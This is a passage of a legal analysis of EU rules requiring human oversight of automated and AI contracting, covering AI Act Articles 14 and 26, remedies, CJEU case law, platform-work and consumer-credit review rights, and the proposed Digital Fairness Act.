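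A company has no framework agreement with a new supplier, but its AI agent can state in every order that the order is subject to approval by the purchasing department. The supplier's confirmation then cannot complete the contract. An internal approval rule does not have this effect if the supplier never learns of it.

Online marketplaces can require human review for all their users. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* reports that eBay has banned AI agents that try to place orders without human review, although it allows some with prior permission. A buyer who uses a banned agent breaks the user agreement, but the purchase from the seller is not necessarily invalid.

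Deployers of high-risk systems can often create the pause on their own. The employer can mark its automated job offers as provisional until a recruiter has checked the whole batch. The tutoring platform can state in its contracts that an automated termination takes effect only after three days and that the platform may withdraw the notice until then. It would have to keep the tutor's login active in the meantime, or the tutor would lose lessons while the overseer reviews the case.

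## What happens to the contract if Article 14 was breached?

A breach of Article 14 will usually leave the contract as it is. The AI Act gives authorities power over AI systems and the companies that sell and use them, but none of its provisions makes a contract void because the system that made it lacked proper oversight. Anyone who wants to escape the contract or get compensation has to rely on another law.

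### What can the authorities do?

Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act in each Member State. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. If the software company in the loan case sold a scoring system that nobody could override, the authority could require it to add an override. This would help future applicants but would not undo the refusals already sent.

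Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets the fines, none of which go to the rejected applicant. It covers Article 14 without naming it, through providers' obligations under Article 16, which include making the system comply with Article 14. It also covers deployers' obligations under Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a software company with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000.

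When authorities set a fine, they consider what the company did to mitigate the harm to the people affected. A lender may therefore get a smaller fine if it reconsiders applications it refused while its oversight was defective. This gives companies an incentive to correct individual decisions but doesn't oblige them to do so.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcement for most systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group. If an employer bought such a system to decide on dismissals, the AI Office would check whether the system's design allowed oversight, and a national authority would check whether the employer had appointed a competent overseer.

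The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding. For example, a large platform that built its own system could offer to reconsider every account it had closed without proper oversight. But the new Article 75b concerns commitments that ensure compliance with the Act, so the AI Office may not be able to insist on redress for past decisions.

### What can the affected person do under the Act?

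Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not require it to decide the complainant's own case. Even this right was missing from the Commission's first proposal, which gave people affected by AI systems no individual rights or remedies, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out.

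Article 86 goes further and gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from almost any Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

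Article 86 covers decisions that are only partly automated, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to solely automated ones. An applicant can therefore ask how the score influenced the result even if a credit officer read the file. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person took part in the decision. The answer may show that the officer simply followed the score, which would be useful in a later claim, but Article 86 does not oblige the lender to change its decision.

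The Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A deployer will probably argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. The exemption for older systems is a more lasting problem because, as worded, it also removes the right to an explanation.

Consumer associations may also be able to sue. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) amended the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies bring claims for groups of consumers, and the amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. A court can order a trader to stop an infringement or to provide redress. Redress can include ending a contract, but only if EU or national law already provides that remedy. An association therefore cannot use the Directive to void a loan that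 the borrower could not have voided alone. The tutor and the supplier of bearings cannot use this route because they are not consumers.

### Does the Act leave room for other remedies?

*Recital 9* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that existing rights and remedies under EU law, including compensation, "remain unaffected and fully applicable". It also preserves national labour law. *Recital 170* (AI Act Service Desk) adds that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whose rights are harmed by AI systems.

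A lender could argue from this that legislators thought existing remedies were sufficient, since they considered what to give individuals and chose a right to complain and a right to an explanation. A borrower could reply that, according to Recital 9, the Act also aims to make existing remedies more effective, so a court should take a breach of Article 14 into account when applying them.

Both arguments can be right, because the recitals preserve existing remedies but do not create new ones. The outcome therefore depends on whether national law attaches a consequence to this kind of breach.

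### Do national rules on unlawful contracts apply?

Many legal systems have a general rule that voids contracts made in breach of the law. Under section 134 of the German Civil Code, a legal transaction that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. Article 3:40 of the Dutch Civil Code voids legal acts that breach a mandatory statutory provision. If the provision protects only one of the parties, the act is merely voidable, meaning it stands until that party objects. The Dutch rule does not apply to provisions that are not meant to affect validity.

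Neither rule voids every contract that involves something illegal. In a standard German example, a shop sells goods after the legal closing time. The shop has broken the law, but the customer owns the goods, because the law regulates opening hours and not sales. German courts also generally uphold a contract if the prohibition applies to only one party, unless the purpose of the prohibition requires otherwise.

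Article 14 fits these rules badly. It tells providers how to design a system and does not forbid anyone from making a contract. The provider is often not a party to the contract. The software company in the loan case breaks the law when it sells a defective scoring system, perhaps years before the lender uses it to grant a particular loan. The defect also affects every contract made using the system. If a missing override button voided them all, thousands of satisfied borrowers could have no valid loan agreement.

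The AI Act has no provision that makes a contract or contractual decision void because Article 14 was breached. Legislators can include such a rule when they want to. German law, for example, expressly makes a dismissal ineffective if the employer did not first consult the works council.

A breach of Article 26 is more directly connected to the contract, because the deployer is usually a party to it. But its duty to appoint a competent overseer still does not prohibit any particular contract. In Article 14, only the two-person check on biometric matches in paragraph 5 comes close to doing so. If a concert venue cancelled a customer's ticket on an unconfirmed match, a German court could plausibly treat the cancellation as a prohibited act and hold it void.

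### What has the Court of Justice decided in comparable cases?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has often decided what happens in private law when a business breaks an EU regulatory duty. Three of its judgments are especially relevant to Article 14.

In *Genil* (C-604/11), two Spanish companies had bought interest-rate swaps from banks that allegedly had not assessed whether the swaps suited them, as the EU investment directive MiFID required. The Spanish court asked the Court of Justice whether such a failure made the contracts void. Danny Busch (2017) explains in *The private law effect of MiFID* that the Court of Justice left the contractual consequences to national law, on two conditions. National rules must not treat claims for breach of MiFID less favourably than similar domestic claims (equivalence), and must not make it practically impossible to exercise rights under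 EU law (effectiveness).

The duty in *Genil* was much more closely connected to the contract than Article 14 is, because the bank owed it to the client before the sale. If EU law did not require nullity there, it is unlikely to require it for a design duty that a software company owes before it knows who the borrower is. But *Genil* does not prevent national law from going further. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Written Observations in Case E-9/25* (2025) describe a pending Liechtenstein case in which a contract term is invalid because it is incompatible with the directive at issue in *Genil*, and a bank customer is claiming interest on the money withheld. In that case the term itself conflicted with the law, whereas the terms of a loan agreement can be lawful even if nobody could oversee the system that approved the loan.

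*OPR-Finance* (C-679/18) shows how powerful nullity can be when national law provides for it. A Czech consumer had borrowed the equivalent of €192, and the lender sued for €307 plus interest without claiming that it had checked whether the consumer could repay. Under Czech law, a loan made without this check was void and the borrower owed only the original sum, provided the borrower objected within three years. The Court held that national courts must examine the breach on their own initiative and apply the penalty without waiting for the borrower to ask. According to *Ex-officio powers of national courts in enforcing Directive 2008/48/EC* (2020), the Court also considered administrative penalties irrelevant to this question because they do not help the consumers who received the loans.

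The CJEU extended this approach in *Nárokuj s.r.o. v EC Financial Services, a.s.* (2024). A consumer had borrowed 50,000 Czech koruny and repaid 85,000 without ever objecting. A company that had acquired the claim sued for the difference. The Court held that full repayment does not cure a lender's failure to check creditworthiness, since the duty to check also serves to hold lenders accountable.

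A borrower might argue that this reasoning also applies to the AI Act, because the Consumer Credit Directive required "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties and Article 99 uses the same words. But nullity in both cases came from a Czech statute written for that specific breach, and no such statute exists for Article 14. The Court decided how national judges must apply such a penalty and did not require every Member State to have one. The cases help more directly if the lack of oversight meant that the lender never properly assessed the borrower, because the borrower can then rely on consumer credit law without Article 14.

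*Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21) is the closest parallel to the AI Act because it concerned product rules. A buyer claimed damages from the manufacturer because the car's software reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023), EU approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the environment. Manufacturers must give each buyer a certificate that the car complies with the law, which creates a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. Member States must therefore give the buyer a right to compensation if the unlawful software caused damage.

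Providers of high-risk AI systems must also declare that their systems comply with the law, but they keep that declaration for the authorities and supply the product to the deployer. The software company certifies nothing to the loan applicant, who may not even know its name. The judgment therefore gives more support to a claim against the software company by the lender than to one by the applicant. But the applicant can point out that Article 14(2) expressly aims to protect fundamental rights, which are mainly those of people like the applicant, not lenders.

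Even if a court accepted the comparison with *Mercedes-Benz Group*, the remedy would be damages, not nullity. After that judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set compensation for buyers at 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price where the manufacturer had only been negligent (VIa ZR 335/21). Those buyers kept their cars, and their contracts with the dealers remained valid.

A later ruling could make it harder for AI providers to defend themselves. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), the CJEU held that official approval of a vehicle does not free its manufacturer from liability, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so their declarations should protect them even less than official approval would.

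### Must national law allow claims for damages?

Scholars disagree about how far EU law obliges Member States to let private parties sue over regulatory breaches. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, argues that the principle of effectiveness regularly requires damages claims for breaches of the EU's digital regulations, including the AI Act. He does not think a rule requires such claims merely because it protects individuals. In *TÜV Rheinland*, a case about defective breast implants, the Court accepted that the product rules protected patients but left the certification body's liability to national law.

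Sierek finds that the Court's decisions do require private claims in two situations, when authorities cannot adequately detect breaches themselves and when the law creates duties between private parties that would have little effect without a right to damages. He acknowledges that other German scholars read the cases differently. Wagner sees no coherent line in them, and Heinze thinks that, at least outside competition law, a private claim requires a rule that protects individuals.

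On Sierek's first test, the case for damages is stronger for Article 26 than for Article 14. An authority can find a missing override control in the documentation or source code, but it is much less likely to notice that a credit officer confirms every refusal within two seconds. The case for Article 26 is also stronger on the second test, because Article 14 creates no duty between the provider and the applicant, while the deployer at least deals with the applicant directly.

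Sierek also gives the main argument against extensive private enforcement, which is that companies may abandon lawful products if they cannot tell what the law requires and face claims from many sides. Article 14 carries this risk because nobody has yet defined how well an overseer must perform for oversight to be effective. Nullity would make the risk worse, because a company can insure against damages or set money aside for them, but it cannot easily prepare to lose every contract it made in a year.

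In a footnote, he mentions invalidating a contract as another possible sanction. The Court case he cites for this concerned an insurance policy and an unfair commercial practice, so the wrong in that case was also how the business had dealt with its customer.

### How could someone claim damages?

In German law, a person who negligently infringes a statute intended to protect others must compensate them (section 823(2) of the Civil Code). Such a claim can cover purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. Many other legal systems have similar rules. Danny Busch writes that in many European jurisdictions a breach of MiFID's rules can amount to a tort, and that the rules generally help define how careful an investment firm must be. Courts could use Article 26 in the same way to decide what a careful lender would have done.

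No court has yet decided whether Article 14 is a protective statute. If it is, claimants could recover only for the kinds of harm it is meant to prevent, which do not include a company's loss on a bad purchase.

Causation is a greater obstacle. The applicant must show that oversight was missing and that an overseer would have prevented the loss by correcting the refusal. Overseers often miss errors, so the lender can argue that a competent officer would probably have confirmed the refusal too.

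A breach of the AI Act still helps the claimant show human error. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, describes the prevailing German view that nobody is liable for an AI system's misconduct as such unless human error can be shown. A lender that appointed no competent overseer has made such an error. A claimant who already has a contract with the company is in a stronger position, because German courts presume fault in contract cases once the claimant has proved a breach, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

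The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will rarely help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. But the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so someone who became clinically depressed after a system ended their contract might have a claim. Lost income, a more expensive loan or discrimination is not enough by itself.

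The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. Under certain conditions, it would have made courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and the output of its AI system. A provider's failure to design a high-risk system for effective human oversight could have triggered this presumption. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants therefore have to rely on national rules of evidence.

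### The borrower, the tutor and the supplier

Assume that the high-risk rules already apply and that oversight was defective in all three cases.

Nullity does not help a refused applicant, because there is no contract to void and voiding the refusal would not create a loan. The applicant can complain to the authority, ask for an explanation and use the GDPR's remedies. If the applicant had to borrow the €8,000 elsewhere at 12 per cent instead of 7, the extra interest would be up to €400 a year. To recover it, the applicant would have to prove that proper oversight would have led to an approval. Few people will sue over that amount, so a complaint that leads the authority to examine the whole system may achieve more.

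**The removed tutor.** If the notice of termination were void, the contract would continue, and the tutor might be able to claim payment for the lessons missed. Some objections to nullity are also weaker here because the platform is both provider and deployer. The company that broke the AI Act also sent the notice, so voiding it would harm no innocent party. However, a court would still have to find that Article 14 prohibits the notice itself, and the article's wording does not support that. The tutor has a better chance under contract law, because a platform that lets a system end contracts without anyone able to correct its mistakes may well have breached its duty to consider the tutor's interests. The platform would then have to show that it was not at fault. A tutor who normally earns €600 a week and was locked out for three weeks could claim up to €1,800, less any costs saved.

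**The supplier who received an unwanted order.** Article 14 probably does not cover the manufacturer's purchasing agent. If it did, and a breach made the contract void, the manufacturer would escape paying for the surplus bearings because its own oversight was defective, while the supplier, which had broken no rule, would lose the sale. Companies could then neglect oversight and keep only the contracts that turned out well. The order should therefore stand unless the rules on mistake or authority release the manufacturer. If the agent's design caused the problem, the manufacturer can try to recover its loss from the software company, provided that the company promised working controls in their contract and did not exclude liability for such losses.

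## Which other EU rules put a human into automated contracting?

The tutor whose contract was ended by a platform's system has a better claim under a law on platform work than under Article 14. Several EU laws regulate particular contractual decisions directly, and most apply whether or not the system is high-risk, or even an AI system. They range from requiring a person to take the decision to granting only a right to speak to someone.

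### Platform work: a person must take the decision

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Under Article 10(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other equally detrimental decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees, so it covers the tutor.

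Article 14 of the AI Act would let the platform's system end the contract as long as an overseer could step in, whereas the Directive requires a human to approve the decision first. The Directive is also stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it has no exceptions for contractual necessity or consent. It covers fixed-rule programs too, so a platform cannot avoid the requirement by replacing its AI system with a rule that deactivates anyone rated below four stars.

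The Directive does not define what it means for a person to "take" a decision. An employee who only clicks "confirm" on the system's recommendation has probably not taken it, though a platform might argue otherwise. The Directive allows for systems that support such decisions, so the employee may look at the tutor's score. But the platform must also provide enough staff to oversee individual decisions, and they need the competence, training and authority to override the system. Those requirements would achieve little if a click were enough. The Amsterdam court that found Uber's reviewers largely symbolic would probably not accept a click either. Someone who only set the four-star threshold would not have taken the decision either.

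The rule makes no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, a ride-hailing platform needs an employee on duty before it can suspend the driver's account. A platform that suspends 60 accounts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs ten hours of staff time a day, far less than the 100 hours needed to review the purchasing agent's 2,000 daily orders.

Decisions on pay and the allocation of work can remain automated unless they are as detrimental as a suspension. For example, the platform might leave the tutor's account open but rank it so low that no pupil finds it. The tutor could argue that a person should have made that decision, but would first have to discover the ranking.

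A platform also may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise overseers for doing their job, a protection the AI Act does not give them. An employee who reinstates many tutors therefore has some defence against a manager who wants fewer exceptions.

### What can a platform worker demand afterwards?

Article 11 of the Directive also gives individual workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to a contact person with whom they can discuss it. If the platform suspends or ends an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

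If a platform's decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it cannot. This deadline can pass before the platform answers a request for review. A tutor who asks for a review ten days after losing their account may get an answer on day 24, but the correction was due by day 14.

Article 11 also excludes "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online intermediaries, who include self-employed people offering services to consumers through an intermediary. The tutor may well be one of them. That regulation entitles business users to a statement of reasons, normally at least 30 days before the platform ends its service to them, and usually to a complaints procedure. The exclusion does not affect Article 10(5), so a person must still make any decision to remove the tutor.

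Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Directive does not say whether a termination that no person decided is void. But Article 10(5) concerns the termination itself, unlike Article 14, which concerns the system's design. Once German law contains the rule, a German court could therefore treat an automated notice as a prohibited act under section 134 of the Civil Code much more easily for a breach of Article 10(5) than for a breach of Article 14.

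### Which countries have adopted the platform rules?

Member States had to put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws, while about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

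Germany is among the late countries. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently called on the federal government to present a draft. The Commission has urged Member States to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

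The delay matters because a directive binds Member States, so a German tutor cannot normally enforce it against a private platform until Germany has passed a law. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the tutor might claim compensation from the state for the delay. For now, the GDPR gives the tutor a more direct claim against the platform. Once Germany passes its law, the rule on human decisions should also cover existing contracts, since only the separate presumption of employment has transitional provisions.

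### Consumer credit: a right to have the decision reviewed

Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 8* notes that the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a right to human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Article 18(8) divides this right into three parts. The applicant can:

- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
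- express their own point of view;
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on whether to grant the credit.

The lender must tell applicants about the right. When it refuses credit, it must also say whether it used automated processing and how the applicant can contest the decision.

The word "involves" makes this right wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a computer calculated the score, the applicant can ask for a review even if a credit officer has properly considered the application. The right applies whatever the loan is for, so it also covers the holiday loans that the Commission's draft guidelines leave out of the high-risk category. A chatbot's reply does not count as human intervention, even though the AI Act lets a lender use a system that is not high-risk to answer complaints.

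The lender may still refuse all its applicants automatically and review only the refusals that applicants contest. The Directive sets no deadline for the review and, unlike the platform rules, does not describe the reviewer's competence or authority. A reviewer who cannot change the decision is hardly reviewing it, but a lender could still assign thousands of requests to one overworked officer. Even after a review, the applicant has no right to the loan.

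The Directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but excludes mortgages. The older Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if they based the decision on automated processing, but gives no matching right to a human review. Rejected mortgage applicants can therefore get one only through the GDPR.

Member States had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Applicants in a country that is late have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

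### Financial services and online platforms: a right to reach a person

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as insurance or an investment account opened online. It added Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive. Under that article, if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can ask to deal with a person before signing, and "in justified cases" afterwards. That person must use the same language as the information given before the contract. Where another EU law already regulates the explanations for a particular financial product, that law generally takes priority.

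Member States had to transpose the Directive by 19 December 2025, as Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) notes, and apply its rules from 19 June 2026.

This right is part of a rule on explaining the contract, so the employee has to answer questions but does not need the power to change a price or reverse a refusal. A patient whose health insurer automatically rejects a claim might have a "justified case" for speaking to someone. The insurer could meet its duty by having an employee explain the rejection clearly, even if that employee has no power to pay the claim.

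The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, goes further on complaints. Since February 2024, all but the smallest online platforms have had to offer an internal complaints procedure to users whose accounts they suspend or close. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms cannot rely on automated tools alone. The requirement covers accounts closed because of what users posted, such as a seller's listing of banned goods, but not a tutor's account closed for low ratings.

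### Smart contracts for sharing data

Article 36 of the Data Act comes closest to the "stop" button in Article 14. It applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. For example, the manufacturer might sell sensor data from its machines to a maintenance company through a program that releases the data every hour and collects the payment. Whoever supplies the program commercially must make sure that someone can interrupt or terminate it, so that it does not keep executing by accident. The supplier must also control access to the program, keep records, make it consistent with the data-sharing agreement and declare that it complies.

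Article 36 applies whether or not the program uses AI, so it covers fixed-rule code that the AI Act does not. It requires only a way to stop the program. Nobody has to watch the program, and neither company has a right to a human review. Stopping it prevents the next release of data but does not retrieve data already sent, and the agreement stays in force. If the manufacturer stops the program without a contractual reason, it may owe the maintenance company damages.

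The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 36 of the Act in its Digital Omnibus. That proposal, which would also amend the GDPR, has not yet been adopted, so Article 36 remains in force for now. The Omnibus on AI, which has become law, did not remove it. Deleting Article 36 would change little for most businesses, since it never covered a program that, for example, pays for bearings on delivery.

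### What is the Commission doing about other contracts?

For contracts outside these sectors, the Commission has so far preferred voluntary tools. In a discussion paper for a forum on 16 October 2025, it identified risks from autonomous systems and unintended outcomes (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*). The paper's options included bringing the UN's Model Law into EU law, issuing recommendations and drafting voluntary contract terms. The Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* page also lists a study of AI-enabled autonomous contracting, dated 18 November 2025.

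The Commission then set up an Expert Group on AI Contracting, which started work in July 2026. The group is to help draft model contract terms for AI contracting in any sector, and guidance for users on choosing a system. *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2026) says that the group's subjects include legal validity, risks and liability, and that it is meant to support small and medium-sized businesses especially.

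The Commission has scheduled two webinars for 9 and 10 December 2026 to collect views from businesses and lawyers. The European Law Institute, which is drafting its own model terms with UNCITRAL, will speak at the first. The second is about choosing a trustworthy system, and its speakers include Amazon.

No company will have to use the model terms, however, and a large supplier can refuse a clause that lets its customers cancel orders.

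### The Digital Fairness Act: the consumer chooses

The planned Digital Fairness Act may give consumers binding rules. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, argued in August 2025 that it should explicitly regulate agents that buy on a user's behalf (MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025)). He warned that without specific safeguards, the reform could leave consumers vulnerable and create legal uncertainty for companies whose business depends on agents. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also called for current rules to be updated because they "assume human decision-making" (BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026)).

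The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Dolejš describes it in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Two of its articles cover software that can take decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. This definition does not depend on the AI Act's, so it may include a printer that reorders ink under a fixed rule. The articles cover a system even if its user approves every purchase.

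A business that offers such a system to consumers would have to make them choose actively, at first use, between three levels of autonomy:

- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only certain contracts, for example those above a price they have set.
- The consumer confirms nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. When the agent asks for approval, it would first have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls the articles on agents the most innovative part of the proposal.

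The three levels correspond to prior approval, approval above a threshold and no approval. The proposal would therefore guarantee consumers a choice about human control, including the choice to give it up. This seems right for shoes, which consumers can usually return within 14 days. It is less convincing for a non-refundable flight, because a consumer who made the choice in January may not have it in mind when the agent books in June.

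Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises other parts of the proposal for leaving people to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. The article does not assess the proposal's rules on agents, but those rules carry a similar risk. Someone who chooses to confirm every contract may soon approve requests without reading them, as programmers do with their coding agents. The middle option looks the most useful because it requires attention only when a purchase is unusual. It would have been a better default.

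EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the Act. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so they are unlikely to take effect before 2028.

### How do these rules compare with Article 14?

| Rule | What must a person do? | Who can demand it? | Which contracts? | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
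| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Authorities | Those that involve a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Decide every restriction, suspension or termination | The worker, and authorities | Platform work, including self-employed work | Deadline was 2 December 2026; only four countries met it |
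| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Explain the assessment and review the decision on request | The applicant | Most consumer credit up to €100,000, but no mortgages | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Talk to the consumer on request | The consumer | Financial services sold at a distance | From 19 June 2026, through national law |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Supervise decisions on complaints | The user who complains | Accounts on online platforms, in cases about users' content | Since February 2024 |
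| Data Act, Article 36 | Nothing, but someone must be able to stop the program | Mainly authorities | Smart contracts for sharing data | Since September 2025; the Commission has proposed deleting it |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Choose how many of the agent's contracts to confirm | The consumer | Consumer purchases through automated systems | No |

Only the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide each case. The Consumer Credit Directive requires less than Article 14 before the decision, because nobody has to monitor the lender's system, but it gives each applicant a right to a review, which Article 14 does not. A lender covered by both laws needs someone to oversee the system and someone to answer applicants. One person could do both if the workload allows.

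### Should business purchasing have a human-review duty?

None of these rules requires anyone to review the manufacturer's order for bearings, a bank's automated refusal of an overdraft to a limited company, or a wholesaler's automated price increase for a restaurant chain. The companies can still agree on human review themselves.

There is a good case for leaving this gap. The manufacturer chose the agent, can limit its budget and bears the loss if it buys too much, so it already has a reason to supervise the agent. A duty to review every order would remove much of the benefit of automation, and tired reviewers might catch few mistakes. There is also little evidence of harm. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* reports that the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found only limited data on current problems with automated contracting, because few consumers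 were using it. The Commission also considered existing consumer law largely adequate, because that law does not depend on a particular technology. Osborne Clarke similarly preferred clearer guidance to additional duties.

The review predates the agents that now make purchases for anyone who pays $20 a month, and it covered consumers, not companies. In a survey it cited, 15 per cent of consumers said they often ended up with purchases or obligations they had not intended, even in regular contracting. More automation could increase that share, although a well-designed agent might reduce it.

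The better argument for closing the gap concerns small businesses. Suppose a café owner uses one agent to buy birthday presents and another to buy coffee beans for the café. Under the Commission's proposal, the first agent's provider would have to offer a choice of autonomy levels, but the second agent's provider would not if it sells only to businesses. The café also has no right to return the beans. Yet the owner may understand the software no better at work than at home, and has too little bargaining power to negotiate with the provider.

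A bad purchase can also harm people other than the buyer. If a care home's agent orders the wrong medicine, the residents bear the risk, so the home's financial interest is not enough to protect them. When a large customer's agent stops ordering, a small supplier may lose most of its income without anyone having considered the decision. Neither problem justifies reviewing every order for bearings. A rule for medicines could require a pharmacist to approve the order, whether software or an employee placed it.

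For the café, the law could require providers to build in spending limits, a setting for when the agent asks for confirmation, and a stop control, without obliging the owner to use them. Providers of consumer agents would need most of these functions anyway if the Digital Fairness Act passes, so extending them to small businesses should cost little. Large companies can negotiate for the same controls. The Commission's model terms may be too weak a substitute, because the café owner would have to know about them and persuade the provider to accept them.
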